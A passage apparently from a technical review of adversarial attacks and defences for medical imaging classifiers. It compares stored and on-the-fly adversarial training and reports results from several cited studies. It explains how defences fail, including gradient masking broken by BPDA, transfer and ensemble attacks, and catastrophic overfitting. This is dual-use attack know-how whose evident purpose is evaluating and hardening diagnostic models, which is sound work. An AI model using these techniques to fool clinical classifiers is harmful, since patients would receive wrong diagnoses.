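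Even the 90% may be too high, because "known" covers any adversarial image that existed before the defence, which may include images the model trained on. A test on stored adversarial images should use held-out patients too.

Retraining only the last layers probably limited this defence. An attacker's changes to an image pass through VGG16 first, and retraining left VGG16 unchanged. The attacker could still shift VGG16's output as far as before, and retraining could only change how the last layers divided that output into "cancer" and "no cancer". Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues didn't retrain the whole network, so we can't tell from their results how much this mattered.

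They also tested other defences, and the order of merit changed with the test. Two of them used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, which removes some of the noise. With the autoencoder in front of the model, the system resisted 70.5% of known adversarial images, and with the autoencoder between VGG16 and the fully connected block it resisted 60.4%. Both are worse than adversarial training. On new attacks the autoencoders did better, because some of the successful images were now visibly altered. A further defence watched for runs of nearly identical queries, which an attacker may send while searching for an adversarial image. It caught none of the known images and 99.5% of the attempts to make new ones. (That would not help against an attacker with a private copy of the model, who has no need to query the hospital's.)

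### Stored attacks can leave a model worse than no defence

The clearest results on training with stored adversarial examples come from outside medicine. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) used 45,222 American census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their attacker can change six numerical fields, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to ε standard deviations each. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network in three ways: on clean records only, on clean records plus ten stored PGD copies generated by attacking the undefended model, and on PGD examples generated during training. They then ran a new attack on each trained model.

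The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, in percent. Guessing scores 50%.

| Model | ε in the fresh attack | Undefended | Stored copies | On the fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | none | 76.5 | 69.6 | 74.0 |
| | 0.1 | 73.1 | 55.0 | 73.3 |
| | 0.2 | 68.8 | 40.4 | 72.5 |
| | 0.3 | 64.1 | 29.6 | 71.9 |
| Neural network | none | 78.3 | 78.6 | 77.5 |
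| | 0.1 | 73.8 | 34.1 | 76.6 |
| | 0.2 | 68.6 | 13.2 | 75.6 |
| | 0.3 | 62.8 | 4.5 | 74.2 |

At ε = 0.2, the logistic regression kept 68.8% with no defence, 72.5% with on-the-fly training and 40.4% with training on stored copies. Training on stored copies therefore left it 28 points worse than no defence, and left the neural network 55 points worse. At ε = 0.3, the neural network's AUC was 0.02, which means the attack had almost perfectly reversed its ranking. Ordinary validation would not have caught this, because on clean records the same network had the highest balanced accuracy of the three.

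Rivas and Frank include the stored copies as a negative control and don't investigate why the copies did harm. Label leaking, as in the two-feature example, is a possible cause. Against a logistic regression, PGD pushes every record of a class in the same direction, and ten of every eleven training records had this shift, so a model could lower its loss a lot by detecting it. To detect a small shift in six fields, a model needs large weights on those fields, and large weights make a fresh attack more damaging. If this is right, the same models should do extremely well on the stored copies, but Rivas and Frank don't report that test.

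These results call for some caution because the researchers don't state how large the alterations in the stored copies were, and they kept only averages over the three runs for these models. Their on-the-fly attack could move a field by at most 0.1 in training, so the rows for ε = 0.1 are the fairest comparison. In those rows, the logistic regression trained with on-the-fly attacks barely beat the undefended one, by 73.3% to 73.1%. Training on stored copies still lowered the score by 18 points, so its harm is clear even at this limit.

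How often this happens with medical images is unknown. An X-ray gives an attacker tens of thousands of pixels to change instead of six fields, and ten attacked copies for every clean record is an unusually high ratio. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) reports a comparable result for medical image tokenizers, which convert a scan into a series of codes. Defences with AUCs of 0.858 to 0.996 on cached attacks fell to about zero on most tokenizers once the attacker accounted for the defence.

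### Five rounds of new patterns

Hirano and colleagues tried a method between stored and on-the-fly training. In each round, they computed ten universal patterns against the current version of Inception V3. They left half of the training images clean, added one of the ten patterns at random to each of the others, and trained for five epochs. After each of the five rounds, they computed a new pattern against the retrained model and applied it to the test images, so each round's result comes from a regenerated test.

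Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020), in *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, had already used this procedure on COVID-Net, a public network that sorts chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. In both studies, some attacks were designed to cause any wrong answer and others to cause a particular one. Retraining had little or no effect on accuracy on clean images.

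| Images | Answer the attacker wants | Change per pixel, in grey levels | Success before (%) | Success after five rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCT | any other | 3.0 | 70.2 | 13.1 |
| OCT | abnormal blood vessels | 3.0 | about 95 | about 25 (25 with no attack) |
| Chest X-ray | any other | 5.5 | 81.7 | 46.7 |
| Chest X-ray | pneumonia | 2.7 | about 95 | about 50 (50 with no attack) |
| Skin lesions | any other | 6.6 | 92.2 | 82.1 |
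| Skin lesions | melanoma | 3.3 | about 95 | about 30 (10 with no attack) |
| COVID-19 X-ray | any wrong one | 4.7 at most | 87.4 | 22.1 |
| COVID-19 X-ray | COVID-19 | 2.4 at most | 84.0 | 16.5 (13 with no attack) |

The papers give the limits as percentages of an average image's magnitude, and the table converts them into grey levels. For the chest X-rays, the limit was 4% of an average Euclidean length of 40,738, or about 1,630. That is about 5.5 grey levels per pixel when spread evenly over 299 by 299 pixels. The conversion assumes that the lengths were calculated from one channel for grey images and three for colour images. The COVID-19 limits in the table are the maximum change to each pixel, so the typical change may be smaller than the table shows.

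When the attacker wants a particular answer, the success rate can't be expected to fall to zero, because that answer is correct for some images. Half of the chest X-rays in the test set show pneumonia, so a model that reads every film correctly still gives the attacker's answer half of the time. Compared with the rate that correct readings alone would produce, retraining removed essentially all of the attack's effect on OCT scans and chest X-rays and most of it on skin lesions.

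The results for attackers who accept any wrong answer are harder to interpret. On chest X-rays, the rate fell from 81.7% to 46.7%, but after the fifth round the attacked model called most films normal and so missed most of the pneumonia. If it had called every film normal, the attack would have changed about 50% of its answers, because half of the films show pneumonia. Two networks, VGG16 and VGG19, had rates of 49.8% and 49.3% without any retraining.

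An overall success rate can hide that most of the remaining errors fall on one group of patients. On OCT, the hardened model still classified about 40% of healthy retinas as having diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the central retina. Healthy scans make up a quarter of the test set, so these errors account for about 10 of the remaining 13 percentage points. In the COVID-19 study, the hardened model still misclassified 45 of the 100 films with other pneumonia, and it made about 51 errors across all 231 films.

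The rates in the two studies aren't quite comparable either. For OCT scans, skin lesions and ordinary chest X-rays, the rate is the share of answers that the attack changed. In the COVID-19 study, Hirano and colleagues count every wrong answer, including those the model would have given without the attack. After retraining, COVID-Net was wrong on roughly 10% of clean films, so the attack accounts for perhaps 12 of the 22.1 percentage points.

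### Why new rounds helped in some cases and not in others

The size of the alteration best matches how much retraining helped. In all five cases where the typical change was about three grey levels or less, retraining reduced the attack's success to, or most of the way to, the level with no attack. It helped much less at 5.5 and 6.6 levels, and the result for the COVID-19 attack with a cap of 4.7 levels fell in between. The pattern comes from only eight results from one research group, and the papers don't point it out. It would be unsurprising, though, because a larger limit allows more alterations, so ten patterns per round cover less of what the attacker can do.

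Another explanation is that an attacker who accepts any wrong answer can switch from one to another. The skin-lesion model chooses among seven diagnoses. After the third round of retraining, the new pattern made it label most lesions as a precancerous keratosis. After the fourth, most were labelled benign keratosis, and after the fifth, melanoma. Each round may have blocked one wrong answer but left others open to the next attack. An attacker who needs the answer to be melanoma can't switch, and retraining cut that attack's success from about 95% to about 30%.

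Both weak results come from attackers who accept any wrong answer, but both attacks also have a limit twice as large as the matching attack with a fixed target, so either difference could explain them. The OCT attacks had the same limit for both aims, and both became much weaker, which is some evidence that the larger limit is the cause. The missing experiment would retrain the skin-lesion model against attacks that accept any wrong answer, but at the 2% limit from the melanoma attack. If the attacks still succeeded, the freedom to change direction would be the better explanation.

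The difference between universal and individual attacks may explain why Balli and colleagues saw no gain from repeated retraining in preliminary experiments on CT images. A universal pattern has to work on most patients at once. Few patterns may be able to do that, so fifty examples over five rounds may represent them fairly well. Balli and colleagues attacked each scan separately, so the attacker could choose a different alteration for every image. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues also attacked images separately. They expect each retraining to lead to another successful attack, and call this process "a never-ending defense".

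Discarding old attacks is a weaker explanation. It can undo the defence in the two-feature example, but Hirano and colleagues also built each round's training images from that round's ten patterns alone, and the OCT model still improved. Five epochs of training may be too few for the model to forget what it learned in earlier rounds.

None of this makes the retrained OCT model safe from an attacker who tailors the alteration to each scan. The universal pattern is only one of the alterations the limit allows, so an attacker who picks the best one for each scan will do at least as well. Neither study by Hirano's group tested such an attack on its retrained models.

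### On-the-fly training on CT images

Balli and colleagues had more success when they switched from training in rounds to training on the fly. Their network scores each CT image from 0 to 3 for how confidently an observer would see a faint object, and estimates where the object is. They split 30,000 images into five parts and trained five models, each tested on a different part held out from its training.

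Before adversarial training, FGSM changed the network's score on up to 75% of images, using alterations too faint to notice. On the hardened models, the same attack almost never succeeded up to ε = 0.01. Its success rate rose at larger values, peaking at about 60% near ε = 0.1, and beyond about 0.2 the hardened and original models did equally badly. The paper doesn't report the ε used in training, so it is unclear whether the 60% peak was a failure within the training limit or the result of an attack well outside it.

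The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 52.3% of images before adversarial training and 7.3% afterwards, or 12.5% for models also trained on attacks against the location estimate. Performance on the original task stayed close to that of human observers. These are the best medical imaging results among the studies here, but there is reason to doubt that the attack was strong. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, so it should nearly always succeed against an undefended network. Here it failed on almost half of the images, while FGSM, a much cruder attack, succeeded on 75% against the same network.

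The network's output may be the cause, because it is a single number that the researchers had to convert into four class scores before the attack could use it. The conversion may have left the attack with poor gradients. If the attack was already working poorly on the original network, a fall to 7.3% could mean that the hardened network is robust or that the attack works even less well on it for the same reason. Rerunning single-step FGSM doesn't show which. PGD with many steps would have been a better test, but the researchers didn't run it.

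### Ten points on a mixed test set

In the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth master's thesis *Curriculum-based adversarial training for robust deep learning models in medical image classification*, Gudemaranahalli Rajkumar (2026) trained DenseNet-121 to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and to classify kidney CT images. She then added adversarial images from five attacks and gradually raised their share during training. On a test set that mixed clean and adversarial images, the adversarially trained models were about 10 to 12 percentage points more accurate than those trained on clean images. This gain is hard to interpret without knowing the details of the experiment.

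The first thing to find out is the mixture. Let $s$ be the share of adversarial images in the test set. The gain on those images alone is

$$\Delta_{\text{adv}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{mixed}} - (1-s)\,\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{s}$$

The thesis abstract describes performance on clean images as comparable, so $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ is close to zero. It doesn't give the share of test images that were adversarial. If half were, a gain of 11 points on the mixture means a gain of 22 points on the attacked images. If a fifth were, it means a gain of 55 points.

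It also doesn't state which model the attacks ran on, and this matters more. If the adversarial test images came from the clean-trained model, the gain is a stored result, and the clean-trained model was at a disadvantage because the images were designed specifically to fool it. If the attacks ran separately on each model, the gain is a regenerated result and much better evidence. The gradual schedule doesn't settle the question, because a developer can raise the share of adversarial images using either a stored folder or fresh attacks. The code should show which model the attack function receives when it builds the test set.

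Using five attacks helps less than it might seem to, because FGSM, BIM, PGD, MI-FGSM (which adds momentum to the steps) and APGD (which adjusts its own step size) all follow the gradient of the model under attack. If all five ran on the clean-trained model, the test set would contain only stored images, with none regenerated against the hardened model.

If only a stored set of adversarial images exists, a simple control is to train a second model on clean images from a different random start and test it on the same set. This model has had no adversarial training, so any advantage it has over the original model comes from the images having been made for the original model's weights. If it also gains 10 points, the hardened model's 10-point gain is no evidence that adversarial training worked.

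## Trying other attack methods under the same limit

An adversarially trained model that resists a new run of its training attack may still fail against a different attack with the same ε limit. Testing the model with a second attack can reveal this, but the test is of little use if the two attacks are nearly the same. Medical papers often report results for FGSM, BIM and PGD side by side, but these are three settings of one procedure. BIM is PGD without the random start, and FGSM is BIM with a single step of size ε. All three follow the gradient of the same loss on the same model, so a defense that stops one will probably stop the others.

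One oncology study trained VGG16 networks to recognise cancer on lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI. Images attacked with PGD made up half of every training batch, and the tests used FGSM, BIM and PGD. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked images by up to 42.9 percentage points on CT, 35.7 on mammograms and 73.2 on MRI. FGSM and BIM are simpler versions of PGD, so these results don't show how the models would handle a different kind of attack.

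Closely related attacks can also fail together. Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology*, adversarially trained a ResNet-50 to classify patches of brain-tumour tissue. At a limit of 8/255, it classified 57.2% of patches correctly under PGD, 57.1% under BIM and 58.5% under MI-FGSM. This agreement is limited evidence of robustness because all three attacks were designed to move the network's internal features away from those of the clean image, which doesn't necessarily change the diagnosis. On a comparison model, all three attacks at 4/255 slightly raised accuracy, from 50.8% to about 51.1%.

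### Choosing attacks that differ

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns in its checklist against running several "nearly-identical" attacks. It recommends at least one attack that uses no gradients, one that uses only the model's final answer, and one transferred from a similar model. The table lists ways a second attack can differ from PGD with cross-entropy loss.

| What changes | Example | When it can find an error that PGD misses |
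|---|---|---|
| The loss | PGD with the Carlini-Wagner objective | The cross-entropy gradient is close to zero because the model is very confident |
| The goal | FAB or the original Carlini-Wagner attack, which look for the smallest change that works | PGD's steps head away from the nearest error |
| The information used | Square, or an attack that sees only final answers | The gradients are misleading |
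| The model attacked | Transfer from a substitute | The substitute's gradients are a better guide than the target's |

Changing an attack's loss function can matter more than improving how it sets its step size. Croce and Hein averaged accuracy under attack across 43 models trained for robustness. PGD with momentum reduced accuracy to 54.8% with cross-entropy loss and to 50.4% with the Carlini-Wagner loss. Their own version of PGD, which adjusts its step size, reduced accuracy to 54.0% with cross-entropy, only 0.8 points lower than PGD with momentum.

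On a two-class medical model, however, swapping these two losses changes almost nothing. Let $s_y$ be the score of the correct class, $s_o$ the score of the other class and $p_y$ the probability of the correct class. The gradients of the two losses are

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p_y)(\nabla s_o - \nabla s_y), \qquad \nabla L_{\text{CW}} = \nabla s_o - \nabla s_y$$

The gradients of the two losses differ only by the positive factor $1-p_y$. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so both losses produce the same steps from the same starting point, unless the model is so confident that $1-p_y$ rounds to zero. The cross-entropy gradient is then zero, so that attack has no direction to step in.

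The benchmark in Dong and colleagues' survey fits this. It reports "CW" results at fixed limits, which suggests that the attack was PGD with the Carlini-Wagner objective. At 8/255, a PGD-trained model that sorts retinal photographs into two classes had 43.3% accuracy under PGD and 42.5% under CW. A four-class version had 30.0% and 27.9%. Since changing only the loss adds little, someone testing a pneumothorax classifier should use FAB, Square or transferred attacks for variety.

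An evaluator who runs several attacks should count a film as correct only if the model reads it correctly under every one. Suppose PGD fools a model on 20 of 100 films and Square fools it on 10, with five films in common. Accuracy is 80% under PGD and 90% under Square, but the model reads only 75 films correctly under both, so the evaluator should report 75%.

### What a transferred attack can show

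A successful transferred attack proves that the model makes an error within the limit, whichever substitute network the attacker used to create it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the target may be robust or the attacker may have chosen a poor substitute. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) measured how much the substitute matters by transferring FGSM and PGD attacks between undefended networks for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and lymph-node tissue, with a limit of about 2.5 grey levels.

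On the retinal task, how well a pretrained target withstood attacks depended heavily on whether the attacker's substitute network had also been pretrained on everyday photographs. The target had an AUC of 0.94 on clean images. Attacks from a pretrained substitute of the same architecture cut this to 0.00, while attacks from a substitute that started from random weights cut it only to 0.80. On lymph-node tissue, where pretraining didn't improve the models, attacks transferred better between networks that had both started from random weights.

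The attacker's training data also mattered. A retinal network trained from random weights had an AUC of 0.86 on clean images. Its AUC fell to 0.44 under attacks from a substitute trained on the same images, 0.56 when the substitute was trained on an equally large set from other patients, and 0.75 when that set was halved. None of these networks had any defence. A hospital that tests an adversarially trained model with attacks from a substitute trained on different data could therefore see equally good results and mistakenly credit them to adversarial training.

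Bortsova and colleagues also ran a control that other evaluators could copy, shuffling the pixels of each perturbation to keep the amount of noise but destroy the pattern. At their chosen limit, the shuffled PGD perturbations left AUC almost unchanged on all three tasks, so the attacks worked because of their pattern and not because they degraded the images.

Hardening the target makes it differ further from an undefended substitute. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) tested the effect on everyday photographs with a limit of 16 grey levels. Hardened targets averaged 48.1% accuracy against attacks from ordinary networks but only 13.2% against attacks from other hardened networks. Malik and colleagues found a much smaller difference in the same direction on tumour tissue. Their hardened ResNet-50 lost 1.4 percentage points of accuracy to PGD attacks from an undefended ResNet-50,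 3.6 to attacks from a different hardened network, and 9.5 to attacks made using its own weights. Tests that transfer attacks to a hardened model should therefore include a hardened substitute.

Attackers can also combine several substitute models. Curl and colleagues found that six gradient attacks transferred with success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%, while an ensemble attack reached 92.3%. That gap may exaggerate the benefit of combining substitutes, because the ensemble used every network in a family, apparently including the target. The networks also weren't trained on medical images, which weakens this evidence as it did the study's 100% success rates.

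### Six attacks on kidney-cancer slides

The most useful medical comparison of attack methods is now several years old. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, trained networks to distinguish three types of kidney cancer on microscope slides from 897 patients and tested them on slides from 249 patients in Aachen. They compared ResNet-50, a related convolutional network called BiT with more pretraining data, and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They hardened each network with PGD at ε = 0.0015 and ran six attacks on the same 450 tiles cut from the test slides.

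The table gives success rates in percent at ε = 0.0015. AdvDrop removes fine detail from the image and has its own strength scale, so its column shows the strongest setting used.

| Network | Training | FGSM | PGD | FAB | AutoAttack | Square | AdvDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | ordinary | 46.0 | 50.2 | 44.4 | 48.7 | 24.0 | 55.8 |
| ResNet | PGD | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 75.8 |
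| BiT | ordinary | 46.0 | 45.6 | 56.4 | 56.9 | 15.8 | 70.0 |
| BiT | PGD | 23.3 | 20.4 | 39.3 | 41.6 | 7.6 | 51.6 |
| ViT | ordinary | 12.9 | 14.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 3.1 | 45.1 |
| ViT | PGD | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 64.4 |

On ResNet, the protection carried over to every attack method that stayed within the limit. PGD fooled the hardened network on 30 tiles and AutoAttack on 31, so testing with PGD alone would have given nearly the right answer. Square also became much less effective.

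On BiT, testing with PGD alone would have been badly misleading. After hardening, PGD succeeded on 20.4% of tiles, while AutoAttack succeeded on 41.6%, about twice as many. FAB alone reached 39.3%, so a search for the smallest change that causes an error could find most of the errors PGD missed. The FGSM column shows one sign that PGD was working poorly, since FGSM's single large step succeeded more often than PGD's many small ones.

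The gap on BiT is probably even worse than it looks, because the success rates include tiles that the model had already misread. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also ran the attacks at ε = 0.1, where Square, FAB and AutoAttack all stopped at 58.0% on the undefended BiT. Three different algorithms probably stopped at the same figure because they had run out of tiles, since the standard versions of these attacks skip images that the model already gets wrong. If so, BiT read about 58% of tiles correctly before the attack. (Each tile carries the label of its whole slide, whether or not it shows a tumour, so a figure this low is plausible.)

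On this reading, PGD training lowered AutoAttack's success rate on correctly classified tiles from 89% to 11% for ResNet, but only from 98% to 87% for BiT. PGD's own success rate on BiT fell by more than half.

The limit is also very small: if pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.0015 is about 0.4 of a grey level, so rounding would erase the alteration, as in the mammography study. At ε = 0.1, 67 times larger, AutoAttack succeeded on 62.0% of tiles with the hardened ResNet and 54.9% with the undefended one. The hardened ResNet therefore resisted different attack methods, but only when the changes were very small.

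Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues write that they applied PGD to the training images, but they don't state whether they recomputed the attacks as the weights changed, so the training could be either fixed-set or on-the-fly. Their public code should show which. The test attacks appear to have targeted each trained model directly, and Square has to query the model it attacks. The PGD column is therefore a regenerated test, and most of the other columns are new-method tests.

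They concluded that adversarial training requires "precise knowledge of the type of attack". This makes more sense if "type" means the kind and size of the alteration than if it means the algorithm. Their ResNet results contradict the algorithm reading, because training with PGD alone cut the success of FGSM, FAB, AutoAttack and Square by 85% or more. PGD training gave no reliable protection against AdvDrop, which isn't bound by the pixel limit.

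The AdvDrop figures are too erratic to show that PGD training makes a model more vulnerable. After training, the attack's success rate rose by about 20 percentage points on ResNet and ViT but fell by 18 on BiT. At AdvDrop's weakest setting, the rate on ResNet barely changed, from 68.7% before PGD training to 68.9% after. On the undefended ResNet, the rate fell from 68.7% to 55.8% as the setting rose. A stronger setting should give the attacker more freedom, so the attack may not have been using it well. This drop accounts for much of the apparent harm from training.

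They mainly recommended using vision transformers in pathology, because the undefended ViT resisted attacks much better than the convolutional networks. Later evidence is mixed. In *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025), an undefended ViT for skin images did worse under attack than ResNet-50 and VGG16, and adversarial training raised its accuracy on attacked images from 27.6% to 90.0%. The literature review in *MIMIR* (2023) describes a comparison in which ResNets beat transformers of the same size under FGSM but lost to them under PGD. It also cites work showing that convolutional networks can match transformers with suitable training settings. In the kidney study, adversarial training also mattered more than architecture, at least for ResNet, because AutoAttack succeeded less often against the adversarially trained ResNet than against the undefended ViT.

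### Larger limits and the cost of changing the method

Two other studies allowed changes large enough that they would survive saving the image. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five collections of small medical images from MedMNIST, a public benchmark. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a model when an attack changes its predicted probabilities. They trained against ten-step PGD at 4/255 and tested with AutoAttack at the same limit. Under attack, the adversarially trained models had a balanced accuracy of 57% to 74%, 6 to 19 percentage points lower than on clean images. Models without adversarial training fell to about 0%.

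The study also suggests why robustness to one attack algorithm might carry over to another. Mouton and colleagues altered each training image until an ordinary network gave a randomly chosen wrong answer, then relabelled the image with that answer. To a radiologist, the images would look unchanged and the labels would look wrong. A fresh network trained on this set still reached 81.6% balanced accuracy on real pneumonia X-rays, so the faint patterns that the attack had altered must carry real diagnostic information. That network's accuracy also fell to 0% under AutoAttack. These faint patterns are nonrobust features, like the faint texture in the earlier two-feature example. If adversarial training makes a model stop relying on them, no attack algorithm can exploit them.

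The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, though. Mouton and colleagues also don't report accuracy under PGD, the training attack, so it's unknown how much accuracy drops when AutoAttack replaces it. Two of the five collections have only two classes, so the standard AutoAttack couldn't have run on them unchanged.

Dong and colleagues' benchmark allows that comparison. They trained ResNet-18 with PGD and several variants, including HAT, then attacked the resulting models at limits from 1/255 to 8/255. On the retinal images, an epoch of PGD training took 53.5 seconds, compared with 16.2 for ordinary training, which is consistent with recomputing attacks throughout training. The table gives accuracy in percent at 8/255 for four grades of diabetic eye disease and three classes of skin lesion.

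| Images and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | CW | AutoAttack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, PGD | 46.7 | 35.8 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 28.3 | 29.2 |
| Retina, HAT | 46.7 | 13.3 | 11.3 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| Skin, PGD | 52.0 | 25.5 | 22.4 | 22.7 | 20.9 | 23.5 |
| Skin, HAT | 57.1 | 20.7 | 14.4 | 13.9 | 12.5 | 19.2 |

For the PGD-trained models, the choice of method made little difference once the attack took more than one step. Moving from PGD to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by less than two points in both cases. With a larger network and a smaller one, the same change lowered it by 3.5 to 4.2 points. The exception was the HAT model for retinal images, whose accuracy fell from 11.3% under PGD to 1.7% under AutoAttack. Even Square, which doesn't use gradients, lowered its accuracy more than PGD did.

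These results and those from the kidney slides suggest that robustness from PGD training usually carries over to other attack methods within the same limit, with a loss of a few percentage points. The hardened BiT and the HAT retinal model are exceptions, and in neither case would the PGD result alone have revealed the size of the problem. AutoAttack took 739 seconds on the retinal images, compared with 23 for PGD, but that is still only about twelve minutes, so running time is a poor reason to leave it out.

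A model's robustness can carry over to an attack it wasn't trained on and still be too weak to be clinically useful. The PGD-trained retinal model graded 28.3% of images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, only slightly more than the 25% expected from picking one of the four grades at random.

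## Checking whether the defence only hides its gradients

The gradient-free Square attack lowered the HAT retinal model's accuracy more than PGD did, so PGD must have missed some errors. One possible reason is gradient masking, in which the model still makes errors within the perturbation limit but its gradients don't lead an attacker to them. Gradient masking can raise a model's accuracy under PGD without making the model more robust.

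### A rounding step in front of the X-ray model

The earlier undefended two-feature model has weights (1, 10), and an attacker may move each feature of a film at (1, 0.2) by 0.3. If the developer rounds each feature to one decimal place before the model scores it, the clean film still scores 3. Rounding doesn't change the earlier attacked film, (0.7, −0.1), so it still scores −0.3 and the model still misclassifies it.

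PGD can no longer reliably find an alteration that causes an error. A tiny change to a feature almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and PGD stays at its starting point however many steps it takes. From a random start, it succeeds only if the model already makes an error there, which happens about 3.5% of the time. Without rounding, 1.25% of the allowed alterations would cause an error. Rounding has therefore made errors nearly three times as common while making PGD fail on most attempts.

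The attacker can get round this by using the real rounding to compute the score, but treating it as if it left the features unchanged when computing the gradient. The gradient of the score is then (1, 10) again, and a single step of 0.3 finds the attacked film. This shortcut is the straight-through estimate. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, extended it into a general method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If $g$ is the step with useless gradients and $f$ is the rest of the model, the attacker picks a smooth function $\hat g$ that behaves like $g$ and computes

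$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \left(\frac{\partial \hat g(x)}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The straight-through estimate is the special case of BPDA where $\hat g(x) = x$. The forward pass still has to use the real $g$. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute there too, the attack became much weaker or failed completely. BPDA also tends to need more steps than ordinary PGD, because each gradient is slightly wrong.

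"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients that don't help an attacker. Its attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Some of the seven used randomness, which an attacker can counter by averaging the gradient over many random draws. The other two defences both used adversarial training. PGD training kept 47% accuracy against attacks that changed each pixel by up to about 8/255 of its range. Cascade adversarial training, which adds stored attacks from an earlier model, kept only 15% at about half that limit, so a defence can be weak without masking its gradients.

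A defence that survives BPDA may still have faced only a weak attack. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild each photograph before classification. With ResNet-50 and perturbations limited to 4/255, accuracy under attack was 5.2% with JPEG compression, 16.3% with a learned compressor called CRDR, and 34.5% with CRDR set to fill in realistic detail. They attacked CRDR using its true gradients and using a second network trained to imitate it, and concluded that gradient masking didn't explain the result. But their attacks ran for only ten steps by default, while Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, so a longer attack might lower the 34.5%.

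Gradient masking can also appear in a model with no defence, if the model is so confident that its cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this in ordinary two-class networks that read marks on scanned ballots.

### How one-step training can cause masking

Training on FGSM can also cause gradient masking, as Tramèr and colleagues found in ImageNet models. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) described a sudden version in *Fast is better than free* and called it catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD drops to zero, although the network still resists the one-step attack it trains on.

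They trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, with perturbations limited to 8/255, and tested them using 50-step PGD with ten restarts. All training below used one-step attacks, and the figures are accuracies in percent.

| Start of the training attack | Step size | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| Clean image, training stopped early | 8/255 | 71.1 | 38.9 |
| Random point | 8/255 | 85.3 | 44.0 |
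| Random point | 10/255 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| Random point | 16/255 | 86.1 | 0.0 |

With a random start and a moderate step, one-step training nearly matched slower PGD training. But the two networks with no robustness did as well on clean photographs as the successful ones, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the failure. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same problem with a one-step version of another attack, DeepFool, so it isn't limited to FGSM.

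In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a network every 100 batches to follow its collapse in robustness. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the one-step attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00, meaning that they had become unrelated. Even an iterated attack could fail to reveal the collapse, as accuracy rose to 86% under PGD with three steps of 2/255. Those steps can move a pixel by at most 6/255, less than the limit of 8/255.

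A developer could hardly have detected the collapse from the training loss. As Pan moved gradually from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights, the loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. Developers who train on one-step attacks therefore need to run a multi-step attack on held-out images during training. If accuracy drops, they can stop early, as Wong and colleagues did, or reset the weights to their running average. Pan's reset worked when the training also penalised differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, but not with plain FGSM training.

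The collapse may be related to label leaking. *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy under FGSM rising rapidly while accuracy under PGD collapses. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a trigger pattern. A network that treats the attack pattern as a clue to the label would behave this way.

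Training on stored attacks removes this cause of masking, but it can't make a rounding step differentiable, and some medical systems include one.

### Four image tokenizers with cached defences

An image tokenizer's encoder computes a series of vectors, and its quantizer replaces each one with the nearest allowed value to produce codes. Like other rounding steps, this one has useless gradients. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, a November 2026 study by Ahmed Loughzali and colleagues, tested defences trained on stored attacks in systems of this kind.

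Loughzali and colleagues used four tokenizers. VQ-16 picks its codes from one learned list, or codebook. UniTok uses eight learned codebooks, and MedITok has the same design but was trained on medical images. FSQ rounds each number to fixed levels and has no learned codebook. The tasks were to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, diabetic eye disease on retinal photographs and malignancy in skin images. They measured accuracy on two paths. On the reconstruction path, a decoder rebuilds the image from the codes and a separate classifier labels it. On the token path, a small classifier works directly from the encoder's vectors.

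The two main attacks damaged different paths. An attack that used the correct labels cut AUC on the reconstruction path to 0.013 or less on all four undefended tokenizers, with a perturbation limit of 2/255, but spared the token path. A label-free attack pushed each vector across the boundary where its code changes, and then farther. At the same limit, it cut MedITok's token-path AUC from 0.919 to 0.239 but did little damage on the reconstruction path.

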